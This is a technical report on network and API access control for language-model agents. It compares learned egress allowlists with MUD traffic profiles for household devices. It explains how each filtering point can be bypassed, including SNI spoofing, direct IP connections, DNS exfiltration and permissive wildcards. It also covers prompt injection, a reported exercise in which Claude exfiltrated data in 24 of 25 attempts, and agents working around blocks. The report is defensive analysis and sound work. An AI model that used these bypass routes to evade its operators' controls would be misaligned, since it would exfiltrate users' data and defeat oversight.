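# Network and API access control for language-model agents whose outbound calls vary by task

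## How outbound access is controlled, and what an agent changes

Organisations have long restricted which outside computers their own machines may contact. A payment terminal needs to reach its bank's servers and little else, so a firewall can block all other connections, leaving a thief who takes over the terminal few places to send the card numbers. Traffic that leaves an environment is called *egress*. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Use Network Firewall to capture the DNS domain names* defines egress filtering as monitoring, and potentially restricting, the information that flows outward from one network to another. The filter usually relies on an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, with a *default-deny* rule that refuses everything else. A denylist permits everything except known bad destinations, so it does little against an attacker who has just registered a new domain.

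A fixed list of permitted destinations suits language-model agents badly, because an agent chooses its destinations while it works. An operator could log a program's outbound connections for a few weeks and then permit only the destinations in the log. That would probably be enough for a payment terminal, but an agent's next task may be quite unlike its last, so it is much less clear that such a list would restrict the agent without also stopping its work.

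### The agent loop

An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, calls tools and reads their results until a task is done. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

They also write the loop as an algorithm. The runtime, which is the software around the model, builds a system prompt from the agent's instructions, its memory and descriptions of the available tools. It puts this prompt and the user's request into a message list *M*. It then repeatedly passes *M* to the model and appends the output *x* to *M*. If *x* is a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function such as fetching a page or executing a shell command, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result to *M*. The loop stops when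 the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model reads all of *M* on every pass, which matters for access control. By the fifth pass, *M* holds the user's request and whatever the first four tools returned, so the address in the fifth call may come from a page that the agent fetched in the fourth. Reading the program's source code would not reveal that address, and reusable instructions do not determine it either. Pirch and colleagues observe that a *skill*, a written description of how to reach a goal with the available tools, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, model and task.

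Suppose that on Monday a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent contacts its model provider on every pass of the loop, clones the repository from a code host, installs the project's dependencies from a package registry, runs the tests and pushes a patch. The next bug will probably require the same three destinations. The standard list in AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation of a sample deployment for coding agents, is similar. It contains GitHub, the package registries npm and PyPI, and AWS's own services.

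On Tuesday the user asks which of several PDF-parsing libraries the project should adopt. The agent queries a search service and opens a dozen unfamiliar sites from the results, including documentation sites, a maintainer's blog, a benchmark on a university server, and a forum thread. Neither the user, the operator, nor the agent could have named these sites before the search results arrived.

### Where a filter can check a request

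A request passes several points on its way out, and a filter can stand at any of them. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent fetches a page about tables from one of the documentation sites. Different information is available at each point:

| Point of check | What a filter can read there |
|---|---|
| Tool call | the tool's name and its arguments, here "fetch" and the full address of the page |
| DNS query | the name `docs.example.org` |
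| IP connection | the number `203.0.113.10` and port 443 |
| TLS handshake | the name `docs.example.org`, as the client wrote it |
| HTTP request, after interception | the method `GET`, the path `/tables`, the headers and any body |

The IP address is the hardest of these to falsify, because a client that gives the wrong address reaches the wrong machine. An address rule also covers every protocol, but it identifies the destination poorly. As Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) point out in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, many servers host several domains on one address, and private sites may sit behind a common provider. A rule that allows the documentation site's address therefore also allows anything else the host serves from that address.

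Filtering by domain name is closer to what an operator intends. Before connecting, a program normally looks up the name's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and a filter on the resolver can block the lookup. The AWS sample resolves names on its list and returns an empty answer for all others. A program that already has a numeric address bypasses the filter because it doesn't need a lookup. AWS accepts this gap for a "confused agent", which normally uses domain names, but not for a sophisticated adversary. DNS queries can also leak data, because a program can put a secret in the name it looks up and an attacker's server will receive the query. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends designated trusted resolvers for this reason.

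A firewall can also read the domain name from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The client's first TLS message, the ClientHello, includes a Server Name Indication (SNI), which tells a server hosting many sites which one the client wants. This field is still plain text in most traffic. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* uses it to build a default-deny filter for agents that browse the web, with six permitted domain patterns, including Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the Python package hosts. The firewall has to let the connection open before it can read the name. On its security blog, AWS describes this as a narrow window for exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, and offers a setting that holds the session until the firewall has verified the name.

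A larger weakness is that the client supplies the name. It can put a permitted name in the SNI field while connecting to a different machine, and a plain domain rule will pass the traffic. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* documents a newer option that closes much of this gap by also checking that DNS returned the destination address for the permitted domain. A hostile site may still be reachable if it shares an address with a permitted one and the provider's servers route by the host name inside the encrypted request instead of the one in the SNI field.

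Encrypting the server name hides more from a network filter. With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026, the client builds two opening messages. The inner one names the real site and is encrypted with a key that the hosting provider has published. The outer one carries harmless values and the provider's public name. An observer can tell which provider the client is contacting but not which of its sites. Rescorla and colleagues include middleboxes that filter on plaintext packet contents among the attackers that ECH has to withstand, so the loss to filters is deliberate. A filter that uses an allowlist will therefore admit all of the provider's sites if the provider's public name is listed, and otherwise block even the permitted ones.

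Operators can still disable ECH by policy on managed machines, or intercept and decrypt the connections, as Rescorla and colleagues mention. Disabling it by policy works only if the client software obeys, and an agent that can install its own software may install a client that doesn't. An operator who runs the resolver can also strip the ECH keys from DNS answers, although a client may carry a key in its configuration. Refusing every opening message with an ECH field could block ordinary clients, because those without a key may send a dummy field so that real use does not stand out. ECH is less of a problem for a DNS filter than for an SNI filter. Encrypted DNS would hide the lookups too, but under default-deny an agent can use an outside resolver only if the operator has put it on the allowlist.

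An *egress proxy* is an intermediary through which all outbound requests must pass. To read an encrypted request, it has to end the encrypted connection and open a second one to the real server, which works only if the agent's environment trusts the proxy's certificates. The proxy can then allow or refuse the request based on its method, path and content. The first example in Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, the documentation of a sandbox service, refuses every HTTP method except `GET`. A rule like that would allow most of Tuesday's reading and block a file upload, but a short secret can still fit into the path of a `GET` request. A proxy also can't easily distinguish a well-formed upload to the user's account on a permitted code host from one to a stranger's account, unless somebody has written a rule for that service.

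A check at the tool call comes before any of this and has the most context, since the tool, its arguments and the task are all known. It is also the only place to catch a request that never crosses the agent's own network. For example, a model provider may run web searches on its own machines, and Pluto Security warns that such searches bypass network egress controls. The check is weakest for shell commands. When the agent asks to run the project's tests, the call contains only a short command, but the test script can then open any connection. NVIDIA's team explains that an application has no visibility into a process after starting it, and that attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

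A tool call shows what an agent intends but not always what happens as a result, and the purpose of network traffic is not always clear from the traffic itself. Pirch and colleagues conclude that agents need filtering at both levels. They give the example of a messaging platform, where a domain rule cannot separate friendly accounts from hostile ones because both use the same servers.

### Why the check has to sit outside the agent

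In August 2026, AWS added domain filters to the web search tool of AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), an agent can attach a list of included or excluded domains to each search, and administrators can set an allowlist at the gateway through which the searches pass. Only the gateway list restricts the agent, because the agent writes the per-search list itself and can change it on the next call.

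Operating systems have long controlled access with a reference monitor, a component that checks every access and that the controlled program can neither alter nor bypass. Pirch and colleagues want the same for agents, treating the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel. They report that in many current agents, the model, the tools and the file access all run within one trust domain, and some of the security policy consists of written instructions to the model.

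Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, checks outbound traffic from sandboxed commands outside the sandbox. These commands can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to an external proxy, so a script that ignores the proxy can't connect. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* adds that the operating system applies the limits to every child process, whatever the model chose to run. The built-in proxy checks only the requested host name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it misses what other name-based filters miss. The policy itself also needs protection. NVIDIA's team points out that coding tools often keep their allowlists in settings files inside the working directory, and says the agent should not be able to change those files, even with the user's approval.

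Operators need these controls because they cannot rely on the model to refuse bad requests. The main reason is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. NVIDIA's team expects such instructions in repositories, pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that coding agents load, and the responses of external tool servers, among other places. The attack works because the agent loop puts the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page in the same message list, and nothing in that list forces the model to treat them differently. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

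Better training makes a bad outcome less likely but does not limit the damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates how likely a failure is from how much harm one could do, and finds that the first has fallen while the second grows with every new permission. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports one exercise from Anthropic's account in which Claude carried out an exfiltration in 24 of 25 attempts. This does not give a rate for ordinary use, but it does rule out the model's own judgement as the last line of defence. A boundary on access limits the damage whatever causes the failure. Willison (2026), in a blog entry of the same title about Anthropic's document, quotes the example that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot be taken out of it, whether by a careless user, a model on a "creative" path or an attacker.

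Tuesday's research task needs the widest access, and it also sends the agent to pages that nobody has vetted, where injected instructions are most likely. The bug fix is safer, and its access is easier to restrict.

### Learning the list from traffic

The manufacturer of a household device can write its allowlist as a machine-readable file that states the connections the device needs (a Manufacturer Usage Description, or MUD profile). The maker of a general-purpose agent cannot know what its users will ask for, and NVIDIA's team concedes that lists that suit everyone are difficult to define. The practical alternative is a *learned allowlist*, which an operator compiles in four steps from the destinations or tools observed in earlier runs.

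The operator first observes which destinations the agent contacts. The AWS sample starts in a mode that logs every DNS query and blocks none, and AWS recommends one to two weeks of real use before changing that mode. Every destination the agent contacts in this period becomes a candidate for the list, including any it reached because of an injected instruction.

The second step is to generalise from the log to rules. An exact host name permits only that host, but in AWS's domain rules a leading dot extends the permission to all subdomains, including hosts the agent has never contacted. The operator must also decide whose traffic to pool. In the AWS sample, each repository can declare its own domains, but the system merges them into one list that applies to every agent session in the network.

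Then the operator *enforces* the list by switching from logging to refusal. If the DNS filter breaks down, the sample lets queries through, because AWS would rather lose the filter for a while than kill sessions that can last eight hours.

Last, the operator has to *maintain* the list, adding entries that new work requires and removing those no task still uses. The pressure is to add, because a missing entry stops somebody's work while an unneeded one bothers nobody. The AWS rollout includes an instruction to add missing domains, and its documentation lists registries for Go, Rust and Alpine Linux as likely additions. It includes no instruction to remove domains, although AWS does consider narrowing some broad entries later.

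### False blocks and excess access

A list can refuse a request that a legitimate task needs, which is a *false block*, or permit access that the task does not need, which is *excess access*. Let *N* be the set of destinations and tools that a task needs, and *A* the set that the policy permits while the task runs. False blocks come from members of *N* that are not in *A*, and excess access is the members of *A* that are not in *N*.

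A list learned from the coding agent's bug fix on Monday contains exactly the three destinations that task needs: the model provider, the code host and the package registry. Tuesday's research task needs fourteen: the model provider, the search service and twelve sites. The list blocks thirteen of them and allows two destinations the task doesn't need. Suppose the operator adds the thirteen, for a list of sixteen. If the agent fixes another bug on Wednesday, thirteen permissions are excess. If it instead researches a different library and needs twelve different sites, all twelve are false blocks and fourteen permissions are excess. The longer list greatly increases excess permissions but barely reduces false blocks for new research.

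Both measures depend on where access is checked. Monday's access to the code host is not excess when measured by domain, but it is mostly excess when measured by HTTP request, since the task needs only one of the millions of repositories on that domain. Broad domain entries hide much of this excess. AWS warns in its guide to domain filtering that the entry `.amazonaws.com`, which an agent may need for AWS services, also admits public storage buckets and other endpoints that AWS hosts for anyone. The sample's wildcard for GitHub content includes GitHub Pages, where any user can publish a site, and AWS calls that a potential route for exfiltration.

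False blocks can be just as hard to count. A page on a permitted domain may load only partially because its scripts and images come from other domains; AWS's documentation site, for example, depends on two other domains. A site may also reject the agent because it detects a bot, which looks like a block to the agent even though the list of permitted domains didn't cause it. Unlike a payment terminal, an agent also reacts to being blocked. The refusal is added to the message list as a tool result, and the model takes it into account when choosing its next action. It may try another source, give up, or look for a way around the block. In Claude Code, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside the sandbox. The user must approve this, and an administrator can disable the option.

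Asking the user is the common compromise between blocking a request and allowing it. Anthropic ships the Claude Code sandbox with no permitted domains, and the user is prompted the first time a command needs a new one. If someone is there to answer, a legitimate request is delayed rather than blocked. But some tasks could trigger a dozen prompts about sites the user has never heard of, and NVIDIA's team warns that people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them.

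## Studies of devices with stable traffic

Researchers first derived allowlists from the traffic of household and industrial devices, such as light bulbs, cameras and sensors. These should be the easiest case, because each device does one job and rarely needs to contact a new server. Any problems the method has with these devices are likely to be worse with agents, whose calls vary by task.

### Why a light bulb needs so little access

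*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8520, defines the Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) format. It distinguishes general-purpose computers, whose owners decide what to use them for, from devices with one specific purpose. Any other use of such a device is by definition unintended. If the device's few intended uses also produce few patterns of communication, the manufacturer can list those patterns and the network can block all other traffic.

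The example given is a light bulb that its owner may want to control from a phone. The bulb may therefore need a rendezvous service, a server through which the phone app can reach it. It has no reason to contact a news service, the refrigerator or a printer. An access list that permits only the rendezvous service will therefore never block traffic the bulb needs, and it will block all other traffic to and from the bulb.

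The argument depends on devices with a narrow purpose producing narrow traffic, and Lear and colleagues acknowledge that they don't always. They exclude general-purpose computers because no manufacturer could foresee their traffic patterns. They also warn that a single-use device may still communicate very broadly, and that MUD alone does not suit it. An agent that only answers research questions would be an example, because it may need any site on the web.

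### From a URL to enforced rules

A device that supports MUD sends the network a URL that identifies the type of device and shows where to find its MUD file, which contains its rules. The device can include the URL in its request for a network address, in its security certificate, or in an announcement to the nearest switch. The router or switch passes the URL to a network management system called a MUD manager. The manager fetches the file over an encrypted connection, usually from the manufacturer's server, and verifies the manufacturer's signature. It then translates the file into settings that the network equipment enforces from outside the device.

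Lear and colleagues designed this mainly to protect the device from attackers. Whether it also protects others from a compromised device depends on how the device communicates its URL and how the network authenticates it, because a device that could claim any URL could choose its own permissions. The file contains only suggestions, which the local administrator may tighten or loosen.

The file consists mostly of access-control entries. Each entry matches traffic by direction, protocol, port and the party at the other end, and accepts or drops whatever it matches. The other party can be a domain name, which is useful because the addresses behind a cloud service change quickly. It can also be a class that the local network fills in, such as "devices from the same manufacturer". Lear and colleagues give a printer as an example, and its rules come to three lines:

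- Allow access to the two printing ports, IPP and LPD.
- Allow web access (HTTP) from the local network.
- Deny all other access.

Anyone can print under these rules, but only someone on the local network can open the printer's management page.

### Learning a profile from months of traffic

Manufacturers had not yet published any profiles when MUD was still a draft, so Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2018) built MUDgee, a tool that generates a profile from a recording of a device's traffic. In *Clear as MUD*, they applied it to 28 consumer devices in a test network, including nine cameras, several smart plugs and bulbs, a printer, a talking doll and an Amazon Echo. The paper gives an observation period of six months. The extended version, *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2019), gives the same period but lists the recording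 processed by MUDgee as 4.5 months long.

MUDgee replays a recording of a device's traffic through a software switch. The switch starts with a few general rules, some of which copy packets to a program that inspects their headers. When this program finds a flow that has no specific rule, it adds a rule for that flow to the switch. By the end of the recording, the switch holds a list of the device's flows.

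A useful rule has to identify the service and ignore incidental details. Servers listen on fixed ports, but a client picks a random port for each connection, so MUDgee has to work out which side is the server. For TCP, it can look for the packet that opened the connection. UDP has no such packet, so the tool compares the amount of traffic in each direction. It also saves the answers to the device's DNS lookups so it can replace the numeric address in a flow with the domain name the device looked up. Finally, it converts the flows into allow rules, and all other traffic is dropped by default.

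One of the simplest devices was a Blipcare blood-pressure monitor, which communicates only when somebody uses it. MUDgee recorded four flows:

| From | To | Protocol | Service port |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | home router | UDP | 53 (DNS) |
| home router | monitor | UDP | 53 (DNS) |
| monitor | `tech.carematix.com` | TCP | 8777 |
| `tech.carematix.com` | monitor | TCP | 8777 |

The monitor looks up one name and uploads the measurement to that server. Hamza and colleagues placed 22 of the 28 devices in the same category, those whose behaviour a limited set of static rules can describe. Some of these devices contacted more hosts. An Awair air-quality monitor, for example, used four hosts at its maker's domain, a public time service and two DNS resolvers.

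A profile can describe a device's traffic correctly and still allow more than the network's owner would accept. When Hamza and colleagues compared the profiles with best practice for industrial control networks, half of the blood-pressure monitor's rules violated it because they let the device communicate directly with the internet. Someone still has to decide which of the connections a device uses should be allowed.

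### Cameras, hubs and voice assistants

A narrow list of allowed connections did not cover the other six devices, some of which were cameras with a well-defined function. A TP-Link camera used only a few ports on the home network, but it also used STUN, a protocol that helps a phone app stream video directly from a camera behind a home router. STUN servers often direct a device to other addresses and ports, which nobody can list in advance. MUDgee therefore allows the device all UDP traffic to and from the internet.

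MUDgee has a similar rule for devices that contact servers without a DNS lookup. If such a device uses more than five addresses on the same port, MUDgee allows every address on that port. Both rules prevent false blocks, but they do so by no longer restricting the destination. A manufacturer could avoid the STUN problem by keeping its servers to a fixed set of addresses and ports, but the operator of a research agent can't do this for the websites the agent visits. If a tool applied the same rule to the agent's traffic, visits to a dozen sites on port 443 would be enough for it to allow the whole encrypted web.

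Of the 28 devices, the Amazon Echo is the most like an agent, because its user's requests help determine what it contacts. It reached `meethue.com` to control a light bulb, and an Australian news site when somebody asked for it. Users can also add new functions, called skills. Hamza and colleagues observe that the manufacturer cannot define the Echo's growing range of endpoints in advance, and call updating the profile the biggest challenge for devices of this type. They generated a 66-rule profile for the Echo and suggest using such a profile as a minimum set of permissions to amend over time. They don't explain who would approve the amendments or how quickly.

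Many sensors and bulbs communicate with a hub over Zigbee, Z-Wave or Bluetooth, and only the hub connects to the internet, so only the hub can have a profile. The SmartThings hub in the study needed only ten rules. But a hub may carry traffic for many devices, and Watrobski, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of Internet of Things Devices* that its profile could then combine the rules for all of them. The network would then be unable to tell which device a connection served. The AWS sample similarly uses one merged list for all agent sessions.

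### Comparing live traffic with known profiles

The extended MUDgee study also uses profiles to identify devices and to notice when they change. Let *M* be the set of entries in a known profile, and *R* the set of entries that describe what a device has done so far. Every 15 minutes or so, the method calculates two scores:

- dynamic similarity = |*R* ∩ *M*| / |*R*|
- static similarity = |*R* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

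Suppose a profile has ten entries, and a device has produced five kinds of flow, four of which are in the profile. Its dynamic similarity is 4/5, or 0.8, and its static similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. If the network enforced this profile, it would refuse one of the five kinds of flow, which would be a false block if the flow was legitimate. It would also permit six kinds of flow that the device has not yet produced. Some of these could be excess access, but the device may need others later.

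Hamza and colleagues tested the method on three months of traffic from 27 devices, starting in May 2018. On average, six profiles tied for the best match at first, and only one remained in less than three hours. The method eventually identified every device correctly. It misidentified only a Netatmo camera, in 2.3% of the intervals, all near the start.

The profiles were tested on the same 2018 traffic used to create them, so the test shows that devices have distinguishable footprints, but not that a profile predicts what a device will do later. A script generated the user activity, repeating its interactions with the devices every six hours. Even with this regular activity, the Echo took about 12 days to show everything in its profile, while an air-quality monitor and a light bulb took less than 17 hours.

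A harder test used older traffic from the same test network, starting in October 2016. Of the 24 devices compared, 16 had different endpoints or ports in 2018. A TP-Link camera had moved from port 50443 to port 443 on the same server. An HP printer's older outbound internet traffic had a dynamic similarity of only 0.25 to its newer profile. With score thresholds chosen on the 2018 data, the method never recognised the August doorbell, the Hue bulb or the Nest smoke sensor, and it recognised the Echo in 65.7% of cases. This is a poor result for lists that are written once and never updated, since most of these single-purpose devices changed within two years.

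Hamza and colleagues recovered most of the lost matches by ignoring subdomains and comparing only main domains. This raised recognition of the doorbell and smoke sensor to 100% and of the bulb to 90.6%. The printer's score rose from 0.25 to 0.83. But ignoring subdomains made products from the same manufacturer harder to tell apart. When the researchers withheld the profile of a WeMo motion sensor, the method misidentified it as a WeMo switch 27.3% of the time. In an allowlist, matching only main domains would act as a wildcard, allowing every subdomain of each listed domain.

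The researchers then attacked four of the devices with floods, port scans and similar methods. They also infected a homemade sensor with Mirai, malware that recruits devices into a botnet, and left only its scanning function active. The infected sensor contacted 30 random addresses per second, and its dynamic similarity fell to zero. A device that does everything in its profile and much more is probably either compromised or running old firmware, and the scores cannot distinguish the two. Hamza and colleagues suggest checking for a completely new main domain, which they consider more likely in a compromised device. An attacker who works through a permitted domain would pass that check. Some attacks, including floods of TCP connection requests, did not show up because they added no new kind of flow. The paper's percentages measure how often the method identified the right device, not how often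 an alarm would be correct.

### What observation misses

Some connections occur only when something goes wrong. The August doorbell and the Dropcam camera contact a public DNS resolver if the home router fails to answer a lookup, and Hamza and colleagues point out that only an internet outage would reveal this. An allowlist without that resolver would seem to work until the router failed, and would then block the device's fallback. In *From Source Code to Network Profile*, Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) add connections that depend on an update or an unusual configuration, and calculate that a few rare connections can keep a profile incomplete even after long observation.

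One remedy is to provoke the rare behaviour on purpose. Watrobski and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend recording a device during setup, normal operation and decommissioning. Setup may involve a firmware update or a cloud service registration that the device never repeats. Decommissioning should include a factory reset, which can remove the device's registration. Within each phase, the analyst varies the conditions, for example by cutting off the internet, blocking the device's preferred DNS servers, or adding another product from the same manufacturer. Switching on a bulb by voice command, phone app or wall switch can also produce different traffic.

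The NIST guide recommends recording a device's traffic both during specific activities and over long periods. A device that learns its owner's habits may behave differently at weekends or on holidays, which a recording of setup would miss. The guide also recommends saving the conditions under which each recording was made, so that a reviewer can later trace a connection to its cause. It gives no measurement of how many more connections this procedure catches than months of ordinary use would.

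Watrobski and colleagues judge a MUD file by whether it lists everything the device may need, since omissions cause false blocks, and leaves out everything else, since extra entries allow excess access. They concede that complete accuracy may be impossible even for the manufacturer. The MUD format adds to the excess because it has no way to limit a permission to specific conditions. If a bulb needs a server once, during setup, the file has to permit that server for as long as it applies to the bulb. The excess is small for a bulb but could be larger for an agent, which may change tasks many times a day.

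An analyst can stage the events that affect a smart light bulb's traffic, such as an outage or a factory reset, because there are few of them. An agent's outbound calls vary by task, so testing it the same way would require staging the requests that users are going to make.

### When the recording contains an attack

More observation does not help if the device is already compromised. MUDgee turns every flow in the recording into a permission, so malicious traffic becomes part of the profile, as Hamza and colleagues acknowledge. The NIST method has the same weakness, since it relies on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the device at any point in the analysis. Later monitoring against a contaminated profile also misses the attacker's traffic, because the profile permits it.

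For a device, the risk of recording an attacker's traffic is manageable because a manufacturer can record a new unit in a laboratory before any attacker could reach it. The NIST guide also tells analysts to check the finished file by hand, and someone who knows the blood-pressure monitor could check its four flows in a minute.

Neither precaution works as well for an agent. The material an agent reads in ordinary work can contain prompt injections, and a recording that left out this material would miss the traffic the operator wanted to learn. Checking by hand is also harder when the log contains hundreds of unfamiliar domains, because an attacker's newly registered site may look no stranger than a maintainer's blog that a research task needed.

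### Reading the source code instead

Lotto and colleagues' tool, AutoMUD, generates a profile from a device's source code instead of recorded traffic, so it can find connections the device has never made. It first locates the programs that use the network, then divides their files into short pieces and indexes them so a language model can retrieve the pieces relevant to a question. With the model's help, it works out which protocols and ports each program uses and whether the program acts as a client or a server. Conventional code makes the final checks and writes the rules.

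AutoMUD accepts a port number only if it can trace the number to a fixed value in the source and the program uses that value as a port. The model's opinion alone is not enough to create a permission. For example, OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, contains a constant called `SSH_CHANNEL_PORT_LISTENER` with the value 2. Despite its name, the constant labels an internal type of channel, so AutoMUD left port 2 out of the profile and recorded the reason. In a separate test, the researchers planted five errors of this sort, which produced 24 unjustified rules in otherwise valid files. A language model acting as reviewer used AutoMUD's records to find and correct all 24.

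The main test used OpenSSH, two download programs (curl and wget) and parts of a Linux kernel. Lotto and colleagues had determined by hand that the profile should contain 23 groups of endpoints. AutoMUD found all 23 and generated the 92 expected rules, four per group to cover both IP versions and both traffic directions. A run took nearly ten hours on average and processed about 60 million tokens. The test was small, and the expected results came from the same team that developed AutoMUD. None of the three programs is the firmware of an actual device, so how well AutoMUD would do on one is still unknown.

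The programs chosen are relevant to agents because coding agents often run curl and OpenSSH from the command line. Source code can show that curl supports a certain protocol on a certain port, but not which server curl will contact, because the user supplies the address at run time. The same is true of an agent's tool for fetching web pages, which gets its addresses from the model.

Source code also shows what a program can do, which may be more than a particular device needs. AutoMUD found that OpenSSH can act as a proxy in some configurations, which the researchers had at first overlooked. A manufacturer would still need to decide whether to permit it. Lotto and colleagues therefore suggest using source code to find the rare connections and using observed traffic to adapt the profile to a particular deployment.

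### How widely manufacturers use MUD

Adoption of MUD has been limited. Lotto and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of producing and maintaining accurate profiles, since the knowledge needed may be spread across a manufacturer's firmware, cloud and network teams. Watrobski and colleagues report that people still write most MUD files by hand, with considerable effort. NIST's project on implementing MUD has ended, leaving further development of its tool to the community.

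A light bulb is about as well suited to an allowlist as a device can be, yet the work of writing and updating the list has been enough to limit MUD's adoption. An agent's list would need updating far more often.

### Which conditions an agent still meets

Profiling worked best for devices with a narrow purpose, and some agents have one. An operator could profile an agent that only fixes bugs in one repository, as on Monday, much like the air-quality monitor. This stops working when the same agent also does research, as on Tuesday, and people buy general-purpose agents because they can do both.

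Devices also run code that stays fixed between updates and largely determines where they connect, so last month's traffic is a reasonable guide to next month's. The software around an agent's model may be just as fixed, but the model chooses the destinations, so two runs can connect to entirely different ones. Device traffic is stable only temporarily, though, as the 16 devices that changed between 2016 and 2018 show.

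MUD also depends on a manufacturer that knows what the device needs. Lear and colleagues use "manufacturer" loosely, for any organisation in the supply chain that takes responsibility for describing the device, including an integrator or a component supplier. Such organisations could describe some of an agent's traffic. The company behind the agent knows which servers provide the model and the updates, and the vendor of a calendar tool knows which server that tool contacts. But no organisation in the supply chain can list in advance the sites that the agent will need for a particular research task.

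Finally, manufacturers sell many identical units, and one profile can serve all of them, which justifies the effort of getting it right. Watrobski and colleagues note, however, that two cameras of the same model may behave very differently if their owners use them for different purposes. Traffic varies much more between copies of an agent, because each has its own user and its own tasks. If one light bulb in a thousand contacts a news site, something is probably wrong with it, whereas one copy of an agent in a thousand may do so simply because its user asked about the news.

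## Why a list learned from past tasks misses the next one

A recording of a device's traffic can miss rare connections, but there are few of these, and an operator who keeps recording will eventually see most of them. This is much less true of an agent, because its destinations depend on the user's request, on chance, and on what the agent reads while it works.

### Why an agent's destinations vary

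The most obvious cause is that tasks differ. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited pages on 7,675 domains, and 59.1% of those domains appeared only once. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations. An allowlist built from these answers would consist mostly of sites that had been useful only once.

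Tasks also differ in how many sites they need. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems. For about 2% of queries, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) drew on more than 30 pages. These were mostly open-ended questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace. Short factual questions often needed two pages or fewer.

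Permitting popular sites instead of previously used ones would still block some of an agent's work. Kirsten and colleagues found that the million most visited sites included only 85% of the domains in AI Overviews and 81% of those that GPT-4o consulted when it had search as a tool. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also reports that Gemini retrieved more distinct sources from outside the 10,000 most popular domains than Google's ordinary search did. A list of a million sites would also hardly restrict an agent.

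The second cause is chance, since the same agent may use different sources when it repeats the same task. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent one cybersecurity question ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses each. In the median pair of reports, just over 1% of the distinct addresses appeared in both, so two reports of typical length would share about two addresses. This result comes from one question and one system, and a list of domains would do better than it suggests because different addresses can belong to the same site.

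Agents' tool choices seem to be more stable than the arguments they pass to those tools. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, tool sequences scored 0.87 and arguments scored 0.69. Arguments varied most when the request was vague, scoring 0.52 against 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The models are now old, and the arguments were things like search phrases and dates, not web addresses, but the gap suggests that a list of tools is easier to learn than a list of destinations.

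The variation in arguments would cause problems for an allowlist, even though Yagubyan calls it benign because it didn't predict whether the agent completed the task. Two documentation sites may answer a question equally well, but if the log contains only one of them, an agent that picks the other gets blocked. For the same reason, an operator can't rely on recording one trial run of a task and permitting only the destinations from that run.

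Operators also can't turn the randomness off. Kirsten and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. When they repeated their queries two months later, the two sets of AI Overviews had only 18% of their pages in common. Part of the difference came from changes in the web, since ordinary Google results overlapped by only 45%. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that a model can't be made fully deterministic in practice, because rounding and the way servers batch requests also affect its output.

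The third cause is that the agent discovers new destinations during the run. On Tuesday, the agent learned of the maintainer's blog from a search result, and the blog may link to a site that no search would have returned. A permitted site can also redirect the agent to another one. Some of these destinations may not have existed when the operator compiled the list, in which case earlier logs could not have included them.

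Permitting every link on a page the agent has already read would prevent most of these false blocks, but an attacker could then get their own server permitted by putting a link to it on such a page.

### Estimating how much a log has missed

In statistics, the *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen before. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) defines it for independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose each connection goes to destination *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. After *n* connections, the missing mass is the sum of *p*ⱼ over all destinations that have not yet appeared. If the operator permits exactly the destinations in the log of those connections, and all the traffic is legitimate, the missing mass is the probability that the list will block the next connection.

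The operator doesn't know these probabilities, but can estimate the missing mass from the log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and the usual method carries their names:

- Good–Turing estimate = destinations that appear exactly once / all observations

For example, if a log has 200 connections and 30 destinations appear exactly once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

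This works because, if *n* + 1 connections are in random order, each has the same chance of being a one-off, meaning the only connection to its destination. The last connection goes to a new destination when it is a one-off, so the chance of that is the expected number of one-offs divided by *n* + 1. The operator can count one-offs only among the first *n* connections, but with a large log this makes little difference.

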